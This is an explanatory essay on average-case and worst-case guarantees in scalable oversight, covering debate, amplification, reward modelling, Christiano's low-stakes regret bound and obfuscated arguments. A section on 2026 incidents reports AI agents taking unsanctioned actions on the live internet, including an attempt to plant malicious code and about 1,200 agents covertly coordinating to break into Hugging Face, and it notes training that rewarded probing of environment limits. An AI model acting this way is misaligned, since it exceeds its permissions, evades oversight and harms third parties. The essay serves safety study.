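# Average-case and worst-case guarantees in scalable oversight

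## Average-case and worst-case guarantees, and the three oversight schemes

Scalable oversight is a family of methods for giving an AI model accurate training feedback on work that people cannot judge well unaided, such as a research plan or a security review of a large codebase. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the difficult cases as "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". These tasks lack clear criteria for success, and people misjudge them systematically, so adding more human judges would not average the errors away. The three best-known schemes, debate, amplification and reward modelling, mainly improve how a model behaves on average. Determining whether the model will ever commit a catastrophic failure, an output so harmful that a single one is unacceptable, requires different evidence.

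Suppose a model answers 999,999 out of a million requests well, and on the remaining one deletes a hospital's patient records and their backups. Its error rate of 0.0001 percent would be excellent on almost any benchmark, but the hospital would still not want the model. Writing down the possible guarantees helps show what the hospital is missing.

### What each guarantee claims

Let f be the model, x an input and f(x) the output. Let D be a distribution over inputs, that is, a specification of how often each input turns up. A loss function L gives every output a number, higher for worse outputs. An average-case guarantee is a bound on the expected loss over D:

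E[L(x, f(x))] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D.

If L is 1 for a bad output and 0 for any other, the expected loss is simply the fraction of bad outputs.

Expected loss can rank a model that occasionally causes a catastrophe above one that only makes harmless slips. Suppose losses range from 0 to 1, with a catastrophe at 1 and a harmless slip at 0.01. The model that deleted the records does so once in a million requests, so its expected loss is 0.000001. A model that only makes harmless slips, once in every thousand requests, has an expected loss ten times as large. Assigning catastrophes a larger loss fixes this in principle. If every catastrophe has a loss of at least M, then an expected loss of at most ε limits the probability of catastrophe to ε/M. But the expected loss has to be estimated from a sample, and a one-in-a-million event may not appear in it.

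The hospital cares about the chance of even one catastrophe over the whole time it uses the model. If each use carries a probability p of catastrophe, and the uses are independent, then a bound δ on that chance over n uses is

P(at least one catastrophe in n uses) = 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ δ.

If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 percent over ten thousand uses, 63 percent over a million and 99.995 percent over ten million. To keep it at 1 percent over a million uses, p has to fall to roughly one in a hundred million. Even if failures are not independent, the chance cannot exceed n times p. But the harm from a single failure can grow. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that a system able to replicate itself may carry one failure into many other systems.

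These are realistic values of n. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), language models now receive billions of queries a day, so even rare behaviour will occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a model that behaves safely throughout a small beta test and then reveals dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. The aviation standard is a catastrophic-failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cautions that even in aviation this figure is a target for the safety argument, not a measured rate. The paper argues that AI developers cannot calculate against an equivalent target because they lack base rates, a system that stays the same over time, and a workable list of the ways it can fail.

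The strictest guarantee drops probabilities over inputs altogether:

for every x in S, f(x) is not catastrophic.

Here S is a stated set of inputs, for example every message that a hospital's software can pass to the model. If the model's outputs are partly random, the claim has to cover every output it could give. Both this claim and the n-use bound count as worst-case guarantees, because a single catastrophe is enough to break either. However, the n-use bound depends on D, while the every-input claim depends only on S.

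That dependence matters because most evidence about a model comes from its training distribution, the distribution of inputs it was trained on. Distribution shift occurs when deployment inputs differ from training inputs, and a bound that holds over one distribution may not hold over another. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) traces the failures that training leaves uncorrected to two sources. Some occur on shifted inputs, which may come from a new domain or an adversary. Others occur without any shift but are too improbable to have appeared in training. None of this matters much in the low-stakes settings that Christiano (2021) describes in *Low stakes alignment*, where a small number of decisions cannot do serious damage before the model is retrained.

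### How the three schemes produce feedback

An overseer is a human, another model, or a combination of the two that judges the trained model's outputs. Training uses these judgements either as a reward signal, which is a score for each output that the model is trained to increase, or as example answers for the model to imitate. Debate, amplification and reward modelling are three ways of making the judgements better than an unaided person's.

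Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*. Two models answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each model trains to maximise its chance of winning. For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, one model might answer Alaska and the other Bali. Alaska's advocate can object that a passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bali's advocate can reply that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument instead of surveying everything relevant to the choice. To save human time, another model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts and score most of the debates. In deployment, the model can answer without debating.

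Amplification gives the overseer assistants instead of advocates. In the version that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, an expert breaks a question drawn from a distribution D into subquestions, passes each to a copy of the current model, and composes an answer from the replies. The model then learns to give the same answer on its own, a step called distillation. At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only what the expert manages alone. Once it can handle simple questions, the expert and the copies together can handle slightly harder ones, and the model trains on those answers. A second model learns to imitate the expert's choices, so the expert does not have to handle every training question.

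In reward modelling, the user's feedback trains a reward model, and the reward model trains the agent. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. The user might compare two attempts at a task or show what a good end state looks like. The reward model learns from this feedback to score behaviour, and the agent learns by trial and error to earn high scores. Both train at the same time, so the user can keep correcting the reward model as the agent finds new things to do. When the user cannot evaluate the work directly, a recursive version uses agents already trained this way to help the user evaluate the next agent.

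In all three schemes, the overseer judges outputs on inputs that come up in training. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview by Filan, Ziegler splits alignment into two tasks, a division he credits to Paul Christiano, who co-wrote both the debate and the amplification papers. The first task is getting a good training signal, and the second is getting a model that never does anything disastrous when nobody is checking. The second task is separate because the signal may take many runs of the model or the time of many people, so developers probably cannot produce it for every action in deployment.

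### Learning with catastrophes

Christiano formalized that second task in 2016 and called it learning with catastrophes. An agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of its observations and actions, along with a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developers can consult an oracle that judges whether a transcript is catastrophic. The oracle accepts any sequence of observations and actions, including hypothetical ones, so the developers can use it before the agent acts in the real world. They cannot consult it during real episodes, because there is no time to send each proposed action to an analyst. The agent fails if even one real episode produces a catastrophic transcript, however much reward it has collected.

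A training method is judged by the probability of catastrophe and by the reward the agent earns assuming no catastrophe occurs. In the batch version of the problem, all training happens before testing. Catastrophes during training don't count, and the developers measure performance and catastrophe probability separately at test time, so good answers can't make up for a catastrophe such as the deleted hospital records.

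Ziegler and colleagues built a small system that adds one sentence to a story and uses a classifier to filter out sentences it scores as injurious. An injury to any character stands in for a catastrophe. On ordinary test data, their baseline classifier let through 2 of 2,447 injurious passages. They measured quality separately, since neither result could be calculated from the other. Human raters preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones 49.3 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no loss of quality.

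Christiano counts a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, in the sense that the developers have a right to expect the agent to cope with them. The plausibility condition plays the same role as the set S above. He also makes the fairly strong assumption that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, no matter what the environment does. If the oracle looked only at outcomes, an environment in which the dam bursts whatever the agent does would make every policy catastrophic, and the problem would have no solution. To avoid this, either the oracle has to judge the agent's decisions or somebody has to limit what the environment can do.

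The problem is easy in theory if the developers can use the oracle without limit. Before each real episode, they run the agent in every possible environment, add any catastrophic transcript they find to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until they find no more. This search takes exponential time. Adversarial training is an attempt to approximate it with an adversary that looks for failures.

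A person can serve as the oracle only while the agent is weak. A capable agent might write software with a flaw that lets an outsider take control of a network, and a human reviewer might miss it. The reviewer would then label the transcript safe, and more searching would not help, because the search can only find failures that the oracle recognises. Christiano concludes that the oracle should be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the agent in training, and that the team also needs a way to find out what the agent knew when it acted. He hopes to build such a team through amplification. Worst-case work therefore also needs scalable oversight to supply the oracle, though searching for failures remains a separate task.

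### Benign and malign failures

Even with a good oracle, ruling out every kind of mistake on every input looks hopeless, and Christiano does not ask for it. He distinguishes benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the model performs badly because it does not know how to handle a situation. Its behaviour may be erratic, or it may serve an outside attacker, much as a security hole would. In a malign failure, the model competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. For example, deleting records because it misread an unfamiliar file format is a benign failure, while deleting them to hide what it did the day before is a malign one.

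Worst-case work, as Christiano defines it, aims to eliminate only malign failures. Eliminating benign failures too would require a model that is competent on every input, which he considers neither possible nor necessary. Malign failures are more dangerous because they systematically push towards the model's own ends and against human interests. They may also be easier to eliminate, because never using its abilities to break the training process is a modest requirement for a model compared with always giving the best answer, and many different models could meet it on every input.

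The line between the two is not always sharp. A system might predict a person's preferences and then search all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A small error in the prediction is incompetence, but the search then applies the system's full ability to the wrong target. Christiano thinks training for corrigibility, roughly a readiness to accept human correction, would make the line clearer, but he calls this hope highly speculative.

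A more immediate difficulty for anyone deploying a model is that benign failures can also be catastrophic. The hospital is no better off if it loses its records through incompetence rather than malice. A guarantee against malign failures would not reduce that risk, so the hospital would need other protections, such as backups that the model cannot reach.

A worst-case guarantee of this kind does not require perfect answers. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* uses Christiano's notion of acceptable behaviour, which has to meet two conditions: a model that always behaves acceptably and also does well on average should be good enough to use, and requiring acceptable behaviour should not make a hard training problem much harder. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing. The story filter that Ziegler and colleagues built relies on this leeway. Its baseline version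 rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages in the test set, and after a rejection the system draws another sentence.

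## Deciding whether average performance is enough

A hospital could reasonably accept an average-case guarantee for a model that drafts appointment letters and refuse one for a model that can delete patient records. A phone call can fix a wrong letter, and the hospital can retrain the model before the errors cause much harm. In 2021, Christiano defined a low-stakes setting that turns this intuition into a bound whose terms a developer can at least try to estimate.

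### The regret bound

A model receives inputs x[1], x[2], …, x[T] and makes one decision for each, giving outputs y[1], y[2], …, y[T]. Let U[t](y) be the expected utility, a measure of how well things turn out overall, if the model outputs y at step t and then behaves as an aligned model would at every later step. An aligned model is one that tries to do what people want. Christiano writes ρ for a bound on the difference between U[t](y) and U[t](y′) for any two outputs y and y′, so a single decision can lower expected utility by at most ρ.

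Because U is defined assuming good behaviour afterwards, ρ includes only the damage that later good behaviour cannot repair. A model that sends a wrong letter can later send a correction, so the lasting loss is small. But if it deletes records and their backups, the whole loss counts against that decision, because nothing the model does later can restore them.

There is also a delay, k, measured in decisions. The developers can train the model on everything that happened up to step t before it makes its decision at step t + k. With k = 100, the model may make about a hundred decisions before it has learned anything from the first.

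The low-stakes goal is to end up within O(ρk√T) of the total utility an aligned model would achieve. The O means "up to a constant factor", which Christiano leaves unspecified. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the permitted shortfall per decision shrinks over the deployment. But the bound is only useful if ρk, the total damage the model can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. This requires, among other things, that no AI system be able to corrupt the training process quickly or to seize resources from people.

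### Why online training deals with distribution shift

Christiano claims that developers in this setting do not have to anticipate distribution shift. They need a good objective and online training, which means continuing to train the model during deployment on the inputs it receives.

His argument starts by supposing that the developers can compute U[t](y) exactly, and takes k = 1 for simplicity. Let y*[t] be the output that an aligned model would give at step t. Then U[t](y[t]) equals U[t+1](y*[t+1]), because both describe the same course of events: the real model acts up to step t, and an aligned one acts from then on. If we add up the shortfalls at every step, neighbouring terms cancel:

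Σ (U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t])) = U[1](y*[1]) − U[T](y[T]), summing over t from 1 to T.

The right-hand side is the utility of acting well throughout minus the utility that the real model achieves. Learning theorists call this gap "regret". The equation shows that the developers can control regret by training the model to shrink the shortfall at each decision.

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes many small adjustments to a model, each reducing its loss on a few examples. If the loss is convex (roughly bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is also a global one), SGD has a proven regret bound that grows with √T. The bound holds for any sequence of inputs, even one that changes halfway through. When the hospital opens a new clinic and unfamiliar requests arrive, the model may do badly until retraining corrects it, but the total harm stays small as long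 as each mistake does little harm. If the developers stop retraining, the bound no longer applies, and the model can do arbitrarily badly on new inputs.

The theorem does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. He argues that if SGD cannot find the best possible model, this limits aligned and unaligned models alike, so the sensible comparison is with the best model that SGD can learn. Any workable alignment method also needs an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and that explanation would supply most of what the bound requires. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with his expectation, and he was prepared to change his mind if other experiments were not.

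For neural networks, the bound is a well-motivated conjecture. It may also compare the model with the wrong alternative. If the hospital would otherwise leave the work with its current staff, it wants to know how the model compares with them, and they may be better than anything SGD can learn.

Developers also cannot really compute U[t](y), because the consequences of a decision may take years to appear. Christiano therefore asks only that the real model match an aligned model in subjective expectation, that is, as judged by someone who does not yet know how things will turn out. It does not have to match the aligned model on every possible course of events.

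### The bound with numbers

Suppose a model makes a million decisions and each can cause a loss of at most one unit, so the total loss can be at most a million units. With a delay of 100 decisions, ρk√T is 1 × 100 × √1,000,000 = 100,000 units, a tenth of that maximum. Cutting the delay to 10 decisions reduces it to 10,000. The table adds a longer delay and a longer deployment.

| Decisions (T) | Delay (k) | ρk√T, with ρ = 1 | Units at stake | Share of the total |
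|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1% |

The share is k/√T, so the bound is informative only when T is larger than k². These figures leave out the constant factor. If the constant were 10, a delay of 100 over a million decisions would make the bound uninformative. The figures are useful for comparing deployments, but they don't certify a maximum loss.

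Now suppose one action can destroy everything, so that ρ is a million units. Even if the developers retrain after every decision, the bound ρk√T is a billion units, a thousand times more than there is to lose, so a model that destroys everything on its first day would satisfy it.

### Classifying a deployment

To apply the definition to a real deployment, a developer has to estimate ρ and k. The following steps are one way to do it.

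1. List the worst single action that the model's permissions allow. Its intended job is irrelevant here, because ρ covers every output that it could give.
2. Work out how much of the damage a competent team could reverse afterwards, and at what cost. The cost of the repair plus whatever they could not restore is the action's contribution to ρ.
3. Measure the delay between a bad action and a corrected model. It includes the time that people need to notice the problem, understand it, retrain the model and put the new version into service. If somebody can switch the model off sooner, use the time to shutdown when estimating the damage.
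4. Count the copies of the model acting at once, and multiply by the number of decisions that each makes during the delay. The result is k.

Multiplying ρ by k gives the damage if every decision goes wrong until the correction arrives. This assumption is pessimistic, but copies of a model share the same weights, so whatever misleads one may well mislead the others.

For example, say the hospital runs 40 copies of its letter-drafting model, each copy writes 25 letters a day, and correction takes a week. That makes 7,000 letters. If each wrong letter costs ten minutes of staff time, the worst week costs about 1,170 hours. The hospital would hate this but could survive it, and the average error rate is a sensible thing for it to measure. (This assumes that a missed appointment does no lasting harm. Letters for urgent cancer referrals would need their own calculation.)

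If the model can also delete the records and their backups, the multiplication no longer matters, because a single deletion would do more harm than the hospital can tolerate. Moving the backups out of the model's reach lowers ρ again. So the same model can be in a low-stakes setting at one hospital and a high-stakes setting at another.

The first step can go wrong because some disasters need a long series of preparations, none of which does any harm alone. Obtaining a password does no harm if the model behaves well from then on, and Christiano's definition assigns all the loss to the action that finally uses it. The developer therefore has to ask what the worst action would be after the model has collected everything it could, not just on its first day. Ziegler, speaking to Filan, suggested another approach, which is to count it as an unacceptable failure when a system starts steering the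 world towards a situation in which it can do more damage, and to make the overseer responsible for catching that. This catches the problem earlier, but only if the overseer can recognise preparations.

A deployment that fails the test is high-stakes, meaning that one or a few decisions can do irreversible damage. In a separate interview with Filan, Christiano imagined a system that works well but, once in every quadrillion decisions, decides to start killing all humans. He prefers to treat such rare failures and distribution shift as one problem, because both involve events that were improbable in training. Ziegler thinks a very intelligent system with any influence over the world could probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a few actions, even after training on a perfect signal.

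### Objections to the low-stakes setting

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher then at DeepMind, liked the low-stakes assumption as a way of setting distribution shift aside, but he doubted that it defined an especially clean problem. He suggested that one could equally well assume that the AI system is trying to optimise the true reward function. Christiano replied that this has no clear meaning when a new kind of input appears and several ways of extending the reward function all fit the training data. Shah tried to remove the ambiguity by imagining a reward for every possible state of the world and requiring that any policy optimal for that reward be beneficial. Christiano asked what form those states would take. He was also wary of assuming optimal policies, because this ignores how much data a model needs in order to learn.

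Christiano prefers the low-stakes assumption mainly because it is about the environment. A researcher who assumes that some part of the algorithm works well will tend to push the difficulty into that part, which he told Filan was like helping yourself to "some sort of magical ingredient". An assumption about the environment offers fewer opportunities to cheat, and if the algorithm itself raises the stakes, the researcher still has to deal with the consequences. Christiano conceded that the separation is imperfect, since U depends partly on the training procedure.

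Shah accepted the argument and rewrote his published opinion to include it. But he liked the setting for a different reason, which was that the developers do not have to specify a perfect reward function in advance, only one that is good enough on the examples the agent trains on.

I think Christiano's preference matters even more to people who deploy models than to researchers. A hospital can check whether a model can reach the backups much more easily than it can check what the model is trying to do.

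Another objection is that the low-stakes setting does not remove the problem of generalising from old inputs to new ones. The model can adapt to each new kind of input after it arrives, but only if the overseer judges that input correctly, so the training signal itself has to generalise. Christiano does not dispute this. He regards the step from questions that people can evaluate to questions that they cannot as a core difficulty, and he wanted a subproblem that would still include it. Scalable oversight is an attempt to provide a correct training signal for the questions people cannot evaluate unaided, which is why a proposed safety case for debate relies on the low-stakes setting.

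Christiano himself also objected that low stakes on each decision do not make a deployment safe. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous harm there if people could not understand what the pieces added up to. In the interview with Filan, he compared this to a very rich person whose instructions to subordinates somehow never lead to anything, and who can never find out whom to hold accountable.

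The regret bound accounts for slow harm, because U covers everything that follows from each decision. But if the overseer's scores leave out some of the harm, even a small omission, repeated over a million decisions, can allow great damage while the measured loss stays low. So an organisation that has established that its stakes are low still has to check whether its overseer can recognise a small step in a bad direction.

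### Agents with internet access in 2026

The classification is fairly easy for a letter-drafting model and harder for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by using software on their own. Two sets of incidents in the summer of 2026 give some idea of how agents fare on the four steps.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what frontier models can do before their public release. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer refused it.

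A tester who measured only the average would have found that 92 percent of the runs stayed within bounds, but would have missed how unevenly the failures were distributed. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's out-of-bounds actions came from one run. The other nine affected runs were among Mythos 5's 43 attempts, a failure rate of about one in five.

AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, and it worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind. It stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so the delay in step 3 was about three days for this deployment. AISI also warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If the maintainer had approved the code, other people might have installed it before anybody noticed, and AISI could not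 have reversed that by deleting a few accounts.

The incident at OpenAI did more damage. During internal evaluations in July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

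Much of this could be reversed, though with effort and disruption. The companies could revoke credentials and rebuild servers. OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and paused some of its training. But agents had copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset, and deleting the dataset does not undo the disclosure to anyone who had already read it.

OpenAI was slow to detect the activity. Its timeline begins on 12 May, when an agent first used an internal service to leave a message for other agents. One team noticed such messages, and some forbidden internet access, in late May. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the activity came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message and eight days after the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several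 warning signs and failed to act on them, and OpenAI agrees that it should have responded faster to some early signals. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

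The number of copies made the problem worse. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), for which three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, describes a coordinated hack that lasted several days. Greenblatt (2026), in a post with the same title, says about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July. They were supposed to be working separately. A developer who had multiplied the risk from one agent by 1,200 would still have missed what the agents could do by sharing discoveries.

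OpenAI has since tried to shorten the delay. It found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Thirty minutes is much shorter than 68 days, but 1,200 agents running at once would still do 600 agent-hours of work in that time, which is tolerable only if none of them can do anything irreversible.

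The incident also shows why online training needs a good objective. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the training environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training reinforced these attempts because they sometimes earned a high reward. Retraining more often on the same faulty reward would have taught the model to probe more.

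Neither incident is a fair sample of ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. OpenAI had also reduced safeguards for its evaluations. When it later tested a model with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Such a drop makes failures much rarer, but it leaves ρ unchanged if the agent still has access to the same systems. Whoever deploys such an agent must either remove the access that makes a single action irreversible or find evidence that the agent will never take that action.

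## What debate, amplification and reward modelling can guarantee

An organisation that cannot remove a model's dangerous access needs to know what its oversight scheme guarantees about the model's behaviour. Researchers have proved theorems about debate and reward modelling, and Christiano has sketched an inductive argument for amplification. Some of these results hold for every question, but they assume debaters or assistants that never make mistakes, and training only makes mistakes rare.

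### Debate between unlimited debaters

The first theorem about debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can answer questions in the class P. If a model gives it a proposed solution, it can also answer questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. With two debaters who take a polynomial number of turns, it can answer questions in PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if this takes exponential time.

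For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play by both debaters gives the correct answer. This theorem holds for every question, without assuming a distribution over questions or allowing an error rate.

For example, suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below a large number x. One debater, Alice, gives a total and the count below x/2. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the two halves must be wrong. The other debater, Bob, names the faulty half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. If x has 300 binary digits, this takes about 300 rounds, although there are around 2³⁰⁰ numbers below x.

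Bob always wins against a false total if he always knows which half is wrong. To know that, he has to count the primes himself, which no known algorithm can do quickly. The theorem therefore assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call these complexity results "analogies only" and base the practical case for debate on a separate claim, that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Whether this holds for human judges and real questions has to be tested empirically.

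When trained models replace the optimal players, the guarantee covers most questions instead of every question. A model trains through self-play, debating copies of itself on sampled questions, and this can only approximate optimal play. If Bob overlooks the flaw in one debate in ten thousand, Alice earns a reward for a falsehood, but the average reward hardly changes. If the deployed model answers without debating, no opponent can catch the falsehood.

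### Obfuscated arguments

The assumption of unlimited computing power matters in practice. In experiments with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*) found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Quick tests show that it has smaller prime factors, but nobody has published them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that they exist picks some number X and claims that there is no such factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But reliably identifying a false claim, here and at every later split, would require factoring the number, so the honest debater can only reply that there is an error somewhere.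 The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest side's long proof that the primality test works. The judge then has two long arguments in which almost any step that anyone checks is correct.

Barnes and Christiano do not expect this trick to defeat debate, because a judge might learn that a primality proof is much easier to check than a search for factors. They were more worried by the physics problems in their experiments, where they could construct dishonest arguments that they could not distinguish from honest ones. Some of the honest arguments had reached about 30 steps with less than half the tree written out. To rule for the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure about a single step, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable.

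If an argument has a thousand steps and one of them is wrong, checking one step at random has a one in a thousand chance of finding the error. A judge could check every step, but then the debate would save no work. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for such a search to work or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe that many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

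Obfuscated arguments are a worse problem than an occasional mistake by Bob, because they can defeat the honest side even when both debaters play as well as they can. The training signal may therefore be wrong for a whole class of questions.

### Doubly-efficient debate

One remedy is to have Alice write out every step of her argument. Bob then points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) studies this and other protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. In this version, the debaters' work grows in proportion to T log T for an argument of T steps, and the number of human judgements does not depend on the argument's length.

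The guarantee has two parts, and both apply to each question separately. Completeness means that an honest Alice convinces the judge of a true claim with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that if Bob is honest, the judge accepts a false claim with probability at most s, whatever Alice does. The dishonest side may have unlimited computing power. If human judgement is deterministic, c is 1 and s is 0, so the honest side always wins. Obfuscation no longer helps, because the flawed step is written out where Bob can find it.

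People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat human judgement as random. This requires a further condition, K-Lipschitzness, which means that if the probability of each human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final conclusion must shift by less than Kδ. Under this condition, a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. A majority vote over about 130 independent repetitions would reduce the error to 1 percent.

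A constant number of judgements can still be very large. With K = 1 and its published constants, the protocol needs about 20 million samples of human judgement for a single disputed step. That is impractical, and the theorem is useful mainly because the number does not grow with the length of the argument.

The protocol also requires the debaters to be able to produce a complete argument that people could check in principle. A model may know something through a short computation that makes sense only to another model. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the human-readable version may then be far too long for the model to write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can accurately predict human judgement on any query. They leave open what happens if the judge is wrong on some set of questions.

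In their account, the debate continues after training without human judges, and the user accepts Alice's output unless Bob objects. This improves on the original proposal by keeping an opponent present in deployment. But the theorem assumes that Bob follows the prescribed strategy, and a trained Bob will follow it only on most inputs. If he stays silent just once, when Alice proposes deleting the hospital's backups, the theorem no longer guarantees the hospital's safety. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies related protocols with a single prover and no opponent, also for computations that depend on human judgement.

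### Prover-estimator debate

If the full argument is too long to write down, the debaters can explore only part of it, and obfuscation becomes possible again. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by changing Bob's role. Alice, the prover, still breaks a claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, now assigns a probability to each subclaim instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. She earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she named its direction correctly. A human judges the final round.

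Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, nine true and one false, and neither debater knows which is false. Bob gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is only ten percentage points off. If she hides the problem in the same way at the next level, he is off by about one point. Alice therefore cannot earn a large reward by obfuscating.

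However, Bob can also defeat a correct argument by assigning slightly low probabilities to many subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when the true answers to its subclaims are corrupted at random, in any pattern that makes each answer wrong with probability at most ε. Their example is a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, someone would have to discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. Here ε is 1/4 and the conclusion certainly changes, so ρ is 4.

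A claim that nothing will ever go wrong is much less stable. "No function in this program deletes the backups" is false if one function does. With 100 functions, a 1 percent chance of error on each is enough to make the conclusion wrong every time, if the errors are arranged so that exactly one function is always at fault. So ρ is 100, the number of subclaims. Worst-case claims naturally take this form. Alice would have to find a more stable argument, for example by supplying overlapping tests so that no single test is decisive. If she cannot, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. This failure is safe, but it makes debate less useful for the claims that a high-stakes deployment most needs.

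The main result about training assumes that Alice settles on a strategy and Bob responds to it as well as he can. Questions come from a distribution μ, and d is the number of levels in the argument. Two conditions must each hold with probability at least 1 − ε/ρ^(d+1) over μ: Alice can answer every subquestion correctly, and her argument is stable. Then in every approximate equilibrium of this kind,

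P(Alice answers correctly) > 1 − 5ε, for questions drawn from μ.

With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees more than 95 percent accuracy, provided that each condition fails on no more than about 0.004 percent of questions. Guaranteeing fewer than one wrong answer in a million requires lowering ε to 0.0000002, and each condition must then fail on fewer than one question in a billion. The proof's bound on Bob's computation grows with 1/ε², so it is 2.5 billion times larger in the second case.

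The guarantee here covers most questions rather than every question, because the probability is over μ. Soundness also holds only on average over μ, so an honest Bob keeps Alice's average reward down but may not beat her on every question. The theorem does not limit how harmful the remaining wrong answers are. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, therefore argues only that good debate performance makes a system "mostly honest", for use where some errors are tolerable.

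An earlier preprint of the theorem also contained an error in the main result because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three of the authors found the error and corrected it by separately bounding the probability that each subclaim is wrong. The current version is dated July 2026. A proof this new and intricate may still contain mistakes, so any deployment that relies on it alone calls for caution.

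### How errors spread through amplification

Amplification has no comparable theorem, but there is a simple inductive argument for it. Suppose the expert always divides a question into easier ones and combines their answers correctly. If the current model answers every easier question correctly, the expert working with copies of it answers every harder one correctly. If distillation reproduces those answers exactly, the next model also answers the harder questions correctly, and the argument repeats at the next level.

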